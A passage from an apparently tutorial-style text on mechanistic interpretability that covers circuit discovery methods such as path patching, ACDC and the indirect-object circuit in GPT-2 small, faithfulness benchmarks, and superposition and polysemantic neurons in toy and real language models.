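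The choice of ablation partly determines what the task is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example of a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its connections only to get each token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Which answer is right depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

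### Paths, gradients and automated search

Patching a head affects everything that reads from it. To isolate one connection, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching. Suppose we want to know how much head A matters through its direct effect on head B's query:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A at its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values, so that A's change can't travel through them. The MLPs recompute.
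3. Record the query that B would compute in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with B's query set to the recorded value, let everything after B recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component or connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. For a component with activation $h$,

$$m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}} \;\approx\; (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})^\top \,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

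One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often use these gradients for a quick first ranking of components before they run real interventions.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the clean value to the corrupted one, which can be badly wrong. The earlier toy induction head gave 98% of its attention to one position because that position had a score of 5 and the other three had scores of 0. The softmax is nearly flat there, so extrapolating its slope predicts that lowering the score to 0 would reduce the position's attention by about 10 percentage points. The actual reduction is 73 points. Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. Averaging over scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives an estimate of 64 points.

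ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) searches for a whole circuit. It starts at the output and works backwards through the model's connections, or edges. At each edge, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit.

A search like this may not find the only possible circuit. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found only for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When two heads or edges can do the same job, small differences in the data may determine which one the algorithm deletes,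 so different circuits are weak evidence for different mechanisms.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences like the one above with the indirect object ("Mary") and not the subject ("John"). Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names. GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the corrupted prompts, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

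You can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. The circuit does roughly this with 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Where they attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before |
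| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last token to the second "John" | Make the name movers avoid "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last token to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
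| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last token to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Replace the name movers if someone removes them |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching from each head to the logits to identify the name movers and negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy names, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by a name mover's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

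They then patched paths into the name movers' queries to find out why these heads attend to "Mary", which led to the S-inhibition heads. These heads transmit both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. By patching in activations from sentences that changed only one of these signals, Wang and colleagues found that

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

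where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. With both signals reversed, the model preferred the wrong name by 3.16, almost as strongly as it normally prefers the right one.

The duplicate token heads and induction heads are one step further back. The induction heads were a surprise because they would normally predict "went" here. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues didn't establish how that works.

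The researchers also left the MLPs intact when they tested the circuit. Ablating a single MLP layer usually had little effect, but ablating all of them after the first made the model fail the task. The circuit therefore explains how attention heads route names when the MLPs are working normally.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests to evaluate the circuit $C$ against the full model $M$. The tests use $F(X)$, the average logit difference when we mean-ablate everything outside $X$.

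- Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.
- Completeness requires the two to stay close under damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. It was small when they chose $K$ at random or removed one whole group, but a greedy search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09.
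- Minimality requires each head $v$ to matter in some context, so that removing $v$ after some set $K$ changes the result noticeably. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For backup head 9.0, the best they could show was a fall from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's total.

Faithfulness is the easiest of these criteria to satisfy. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the final circuit did, but it was visibly less complete. Both circuits failed seriously under the greedy search, which found sets that mixed heads from several groups in ways Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret.

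The explanation did make a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" increased how often GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely, from 0.7% to 23% of the time. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

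### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their behaviour and compensated for most of the loss, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, but they didn't test this.

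Self-repair can make important heads look unimportant. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary noising gave the primary name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When downstream heads were held at their values from the unpatched run to stop them compensating, the primary name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

The reverse problem is finding a backup that does nothing until something else fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three name movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, but removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together. Gong and colleagues measured each remaining head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, then ranked heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other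 head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the method was finding backups for these name movers, not just heads that react to any damage. Someone must identify the primary heads before the method can be used.

When a circuit is disabled, the remaining heads can add to the damage instead of repairing it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at once reduced the logit difference by less than patching only the 26 in the circuit. With the circuit disabled, the other heads must therefore on balance push the output towards the wrong name.

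### One circuit, many scores

The 87% score for the IOI circuit also depends on how you measure it. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated whole heads at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the ablation method. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores still. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

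Scores also varied widely between individual prompts, often by tens of percentage points, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour better than its behaviour on a given prompt.

Later papers report similar problems. Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing edges, rather than only those ACDC had chosen, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B that scored a perfect 1.00 in a patching test but only 0.35 when it was run alone on the task, even though it contained 371 of the model's 528 components. A faithfulness score means little unless it is reported with the type of ablation, the unit and the positions.

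### Where the methods stand

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that fixes these choices. Its circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The score for a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and summarise the curve in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

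The same result can be good by one of these measures and bad by the other. Without its negative name movers, Wang's circuit has a logit difference of 4.07, higher than the full model's 3.56. This excess is an improvement under CPR but an error under CMD. CMD is the better guide if the aim is to explain what the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer.

In the first results, attribution patching on edges with integrated gradients did best on average. Its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching of each edge didn't always score best, perhaps because limited compute forced Mueller and colleagues to use fewer examples for it, or because it still scores edges one at a time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition that three teams entered. One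 team raised CPR on the same GPT-2 task from 1.85 to 2.43 by averaging the scores of several methods. Another got strong CMD results, partly by discarding edges that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents the method that now leads the official ranking, which uses CPR. The method learns a ranking of all components by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, mostly keeps the highest-ranked components, mostly replaces the rest with activations from the other prompt, and adjusts the component ranking to favour the right answer. The method's average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

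A score of 5.6 means that the circuits typically prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does, not that they are 5.6 times as faithful. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR, and their circuits also did well on a second measure, based on how often small circuits choose the right answer. But *Slaying the Hydra* compares the published Matryoshka circuits with those from JuntaLearner, a newer method that tests sets of components together. When 1 − CMD is summed over 12 combinations of model and task, where 12 would be perfect, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka 1.0. Matryoshka's circuits still recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes.

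JuntaLearner had only a small advantage over patching heads one at a time. A separate comparison on 15 combinations of model and task measured how thoroughly removing each method's top heads disabled the behaviour, and JuntaLearner scored 0.65 to patching's 0.64. It was mainly faster on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

We can't learn what a component does from a ranking, even an excellent one. Wang and colleagues had to work that out separately for each group of heads, and doing the same for an MLP layer means interpreting thousands of neurons.

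## Why one neuron can respond to many things

Many neurons in an MLP layer respond to several apparently unrelated properties of the text, which makes the layer much harder to interpret. These neurons are called polysemantic, while neurons that respond to only one property are called monosemantic. Polysemanticity is an observation, made when someone looks at what activates a neuron and finds no single description that fits.

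Superposition is the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, though it isn't the only possible one. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap, and a neuron will usually contribute to several of them. Templeton and colleagues trace the modern form of the idea to earlier research on word embeddings.

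A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the earlier example of "queens" and "kings", both neurons responded to both plural and female, but there were only two features and their directions were perpendicular. Rotating the axes would have given each feature its own neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions, since rotation doesn't change the angles between them. Under their definition, the feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder (a fixed procedure for reading values back) must still recover every feature to a chosen accuracy.

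### A network with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition does occur in trained networks by building one whose features they knew in advance. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. A matrix $W$ compresses it into a vector $h$ with only $m$ dimensions, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

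Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Using one matrix for both steps leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment, the network had 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions. Without the ReLU, it always kept only the five most important features, at right angles to one another. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first placing the less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

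Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two effects. Representing a feature reduces the error on that feature. But if its direction overlaps with another feature's, the activity of each changes the value the network recovers for the other. This is called interference. In a linear network, interference always cancels the gain. A ReLU removes negative interference, and sparsity makes the remaining interference rarer, so storing extra features can reduce the total error.

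### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, two equally important features stored in one dimension, can be worked out by hand. Suppose each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (value 0). A network with no bias can store the features with opposite signs, $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the output is $(\text{ReLU}(h), \text{ReLU}(-h))$.

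| Input | $h$ | Output | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | $p^2$ |

The network makes a mistake only when both features are present, so its expected loss is $2p^2$. If it instead gives the whole dimension to one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, the expected loss is $p$. Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss when $2p^2 < p$, which means $p < 0.5$. At $p = 0.01$, sharing reduces the loss from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of 50.

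The exact threshold depends on what we compare sharing with. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can reduce its loss on a dropped feature from $p$ to $p(1-p)$ by always outputting the feature's mean. Compared with this, the shared code above has a lower loss only when $p < 1/3$.

The ReLU is essential. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of $h$ explains only half the variance of either feature, however sparse they are, because the other feature always contributes the other half. With the ReLU, the explained share is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 99% at $p = 0.01$. A linear probe, which uses a single weighted sum, can therefore score badly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

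### Five features in two dimensions

Now suppose that five features share a plane, with directions of length 1 spaced 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. The overlap between neighbours is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, and between features two steps apart it is $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. If only feature 1 is present, the values before the bias and ReLU are

$$W^\top W x = (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

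The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two small positive values, but it would reduce the correct value from 1 to 0.69. Lengthening the directions can compensate for this. If every squared length is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, the output is exactly $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. This works only for features that are either 0 or 1. A feature with value 0.5 would be output as about 0.28, so when values vary, as they do in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the trained network has a negative bias closer to zero and its output contains some error.

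When two features are present, the result depends on which two. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), with length-1 directions and no bias, two neighbouring features each come back as 1.31 instead of 1. The errors are much larger with features 1 and 3. Each comes back as 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them but is absent, comes back as 0.62. The pentagon is useful only if such combinations are rare.

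Shi and colleagues note that the number of directions whose pairwise overlaps stay below a fixed limit can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. These small overlaps add up. If 100 other features are active at value 1, their combined interference is typically around 0.16. A layer can therefore store a huge number of features as long as few are active at once. The number that can be active depends on the decoder. To read back every combination of $k$ active features, a single linear map needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as $k^2$, while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width roughly proportional to $k$.

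### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

When a network has one dimension for two features, it can learn to drop the second feature, give it the whole dimension, or store both in superposition. Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes while varying the sparsity of both features and the importance $I$ of the second relative to the first. They found that the best weights jump at the boundaries between outcomes, for example from $[1, 0]$ to $[1, -1]$, and they call this a phase change.

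The worked case shows why. Sharing now costs $(1 + I)p^2$, while keeping only the more important feature costs $p$ times the importance of the other. Sharing wins when

$$p < \frac{\min(1, I)}{1 + I}$$

The two losses cross at this point, so the best solution switches directly from one to the other. The limit is 0.5 for equally important features, but only about 0.09 if one is ten times as important as the other. This fits the observation in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) that features of similar importance are more likely to be in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom McGrath calculated the exact losses for a version without a bias and found a region missing from the original map, where the features are frequent and both important. There, both weights can be near 0.71, so the network stores something close to the sum of the two features.

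To study larger arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly all features, including $i$ itself, point along the direction of feature $i$. Instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1, the values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape.

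| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with many dimensions can contain many such groups, each in its own perpendicular subspace, so features interfere only within their group. Unequal features distort the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the other four formed two opposite pairs.

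The shapes may not matter much for real models. Elhage and colleagues suspected that they were at least partly peculiar to this toy model. Shi and colleagues report that other training objectives produce one large block of overlapping features, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles.

### From shared directions to shared neurons

The compressed space described so far has no neurons, because nothing distinguishes its axes from other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* also tests a network with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which has five neurons for ten features, and shows that superposition can make neurons polysemantic. When the features are frequent enough, some neurons respond to a single feature. When each feature is active between 5% and 8% of the time, the network stores eight features and every neuron is polysemantic. Below about 4%, each feature corresponds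 to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so all ten features fit, and each neuron responds to four of them.

An MLP layer has to compute new features as well as store existing ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each feature with fewer neurons than features. Each absolute value would need two ReLU neurons if computed separately, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The trained network instead shared neurons between features. In one recurring pattern, a neuron wrongly excited the output of another feature, a second neuron inhibited that output more strongly, and the final ReLU removed the negative remainder.

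Shi and colleagues summarise later attempts to show this kind of sharing, which had mixed results. One team trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. A second team traced this advantage to a linear mixing of the features that the architecture had introduced into the task, and the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. A third team also removed the mixing and found that a network trained on squared error ignored half the features. But when they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more, the network used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. A shortage of neurons is therefore not enough to make training find a shared computation, because the result also depends on the loss function.

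### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The simplest alternative is that features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons, as with "queens" and "kings". This can happen in an MLP layer too. For example, a layer can multiply two numbers using

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

with some neurons responding to $x + y$ and others to $x - y$. A neuron of the first kind is active when either number is large, so someone who tests one number at a time would probably call it polysemantic. There are only two quantities here, and no shortage of dimensions.

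A layer can also use a nonlinear code, in which a property doesn't correspond to a direction. For example, two neurons could store the time on a clock face as the cosine and sine of the hour hand's angle. Because the cosine neuron stores only one coordinate of a circle, it has the same activation, 0.5, at two o'clock and at ten o'clock, and so appears to respond to two unrelated hours. Elhage and colleagues expect nonlinear codes to be inefficient for networks in general, but Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in trained language models vary along curves.

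A third cause is chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. A longer report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a network with $n$ features and $m \ge n$ neurons. Every feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while a penalty on activations reduces all of them by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until only the neuron that happened to have the strongest connection to a feature represents it.

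In a layer of $m$ neurons, two given features start out with the same strongest neuron with probability $1/m$. With $n$ features, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so we should expect about $n^2/(2m)$ collisions. In half of them, the two weights have opposite signs. The output ReLU can then tell the features apart, as in the worked case above, and nothing pushes them onto different neurons. If the signs are the same, the features interfere, and at least one is pushed off that neuron. That leaves about $n^2/(4m)$ polysemantic neurons, which roughly matched the experiments. For 100 features, this formula gives 25 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 100 and 2.5 in a layer of 1,000.

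This makes the problem harder to solve with wider layers. A layer with $n$ features no longer needs superposition once it has $n$ dimensions, but it needs a width of around $n^2$ to make accidental sharing rare. It is less clear how often such sharing happens in practice. Developers rarely use this penalty on activations, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. The toy data also never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did no harm. One reader of the longer report predicted that the effect would shrink, perhaps to nothing, if features often occurred together.

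Finally, a neuron may have a single meaning that the researcher's categories split in two. A neuron that is active for both a financial bank and a river bank may respond to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most neurons shared between the senses of a word are of this kind, and that only a small remainder fits superposition. Standard measures of polysemanticity count both kinds of neuron, so they can overstate the amount of superposition.

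### What superposition does to circuits

Even after finding all the right features, we can't directly see how they connect. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature on another. We compute it by multiplying the direction the first feature writes by any matrices in between and by the direction the second feature reads. The entries in the token-to-token tables for one-layer attention models are virtual weights.

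In the toy model, the virtual weights are the entries of $W^\top W$. The task is only to copy each feature to the output, so for the pentagon, five weights of 1 and zeros everywhere else would be enough. In the actual matrix, ten of the other 20 entries are 0.31 and ten are −0.81. A researcher who read them as a circuit would conclude that every feature excites two others and strongly inhibits the remaining two. Activity does pass along these connections, but they do nothing useful and exist only because the features share two dimensions.

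Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call them interference weights. They consider defining interference either as the difference between the actual weights and those of an ideal model with no compression, or as any individual weight that can be removed without increasing the loss. They trained the same network from two random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

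Researchers can't always separate interference weights from real ones by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues built a harder case, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the network has to approximate a more complicated set of connections, and found that the two kinds of weight overlapped in size. The researchers had already noticed what looked like the same problem in a real one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text. Testing every weight in a large model isn't practical, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, and the dictionaries that Anthropic trains already have tens of millions of features.

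Olah and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, but they think interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. They turned to attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, largely to avoid these weights.

### Interference weights in a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson found interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, August 2026). The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To avoid working with polysemantic neurons, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the MLP's output, and kept the remaining error as a separate term. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits, which turned 2.9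 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

Each weight gets two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. If $a$ is the list of the weight's contributions to all the logits and $p$ the list of output probabilities, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

averaged over text. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from the current token to a single logit, the expression inside the average becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 p_j(1 - p_j)$ whenever that token is present, where $p_j$ is the probability of the predicted token. A weight of 5 towards a token with a probability of one in a million therefore scores about 0.00001, while a weight of 2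 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.42. A large weight can be almost irrelevant.

The researchers measure a weight's helpfulness as the average change in the loss when they remove it. The weight is helpful if the loss rises and harmful if it falls.

The clearest example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness was about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place, among other plausible endings in capital letters. In other cases the largest weights are helpful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

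Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of weights increased the loss by only 0.01 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% increased the loss by about 0.07 nats.

People still couldn't read the resulting model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Even after excluding those that could be due to chance, tens of millions of helpful weights would remain in the full set, many more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that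 the same model might look much sparser in terms of, for example, parts of speech.

### The evidence in large language models

The usual argument for superposition in large models is that they have more features than dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points out that Templeton and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. However, researchers choose how many directions a sparse autoencoder learns, and it can split one feature of the model into several. The count therefore supports superposition only if most of the learned directions are distinct features of the model.

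The evidence is firmer at the two ends of a model, where we can naturally treat the tokens as the features. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. The "utions" weight results directly from representing 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions, and it doesn't depend on the transcoder. Shi and colleagues also describe a study of how this overlap affects the loss. If interference between tokens limits performance, the loss should be roughly proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the model. The fit to open language models gave $1/m^{0.91}$, which is close. But that study examined only the unembedding, and a matching exponent doesn't prove that interference is the cause.

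Much less is known about neurons in the middle layers, where an explanation is most needed. Barez and colleagues list superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons alone don't imply superposition. They add that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from superposition and how much from rotated features or accidents of training. Demonstrating superposition in a particular MLP layer would require showing that the layer has more recoverable features than neurons.

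## Testing whether single neurons can serve as units

Whatever makes neurons polysemantic, people who study an MLP layer have to decide whether to use its neurons as units. One good reason to use them is that the model itself computes their values, so researchers don't have to train a second network and account for its errors. Most researchers nevertheless moved on to other units between 2020 and 2023. In October and November 2026, three studies argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed, and critics soon replied.

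A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. In the Llama and Qwen models that the 2026 studies examined, each neuron has two sets of input weights:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot h), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $h$ is the stream vector as the layer receives it, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When the gate value $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h$ is strongly negative, the neuron adds almost nothing. When it is positive, the activation has the same sign as $w_{\text{up}} \cdot h$. For example, a gate value of 3 and an up value of −2 give $a \approx 2.86 \times (-2) \approx -5.7$, so the neuron adds $-5.7\,w_{\text{out}}$. Such a neuron can have positive or negative activations, and the two may need separate descriptions.

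### What makes a neuron fire

The obvious way to describe a neuron is to run the model on a lot of text, collect the passages where the neuron is most active, and look for what they have in common. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 passages with a neuron's activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and some text, and it predicted the activation at each token. They scored the description by how closely the predictions tracked the real activations.

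Most descriptions scored badly. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, they captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. But a low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no simple description, because the tool that wrote the description may have missed it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron that seemed to have several unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the text before each token.

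A description that fits a neuron's top examples can also be wrong about its other activations. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, activates weakly on stories about voyages in general and steam engines. The description also depends on which text is searched. A neuron that responds to both contracts and baseball will look like a contract neuron to anyone who searches only legal documents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite work from 2021 by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

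Even an accurate account of when a neuron fires can miss its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap's example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active for one prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". The automated description of its activations doesn't mention John. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so anyone who interpreted $w_{\text{out}}$ without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

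### What a neuron writes

A neuron always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation, so we can try to interpret that vector directly. The simplest method is the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. People also use it on the whole residual stream after some layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

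*U-Space* (2026) points out that this assumes the layers between $\ell$ and the unembedding act as the identity, changing nothing. That assumption is reasonable near the end of the model but can be badly wrong earlier.

For example, a residual stream might have two dimensions, with unembedding directions $(1, 0)$ for "Paris" and $(0, 1)$ for "Rome". If a neuron writes $(0, 1)$, the logit lens gives "Rome". But if later layers usually respond to this vector by adding $(0.9, -0.8)$, the sum that reaches the output is $(0.9, 0.2)$, so the neuron mostly promotes "Paris".

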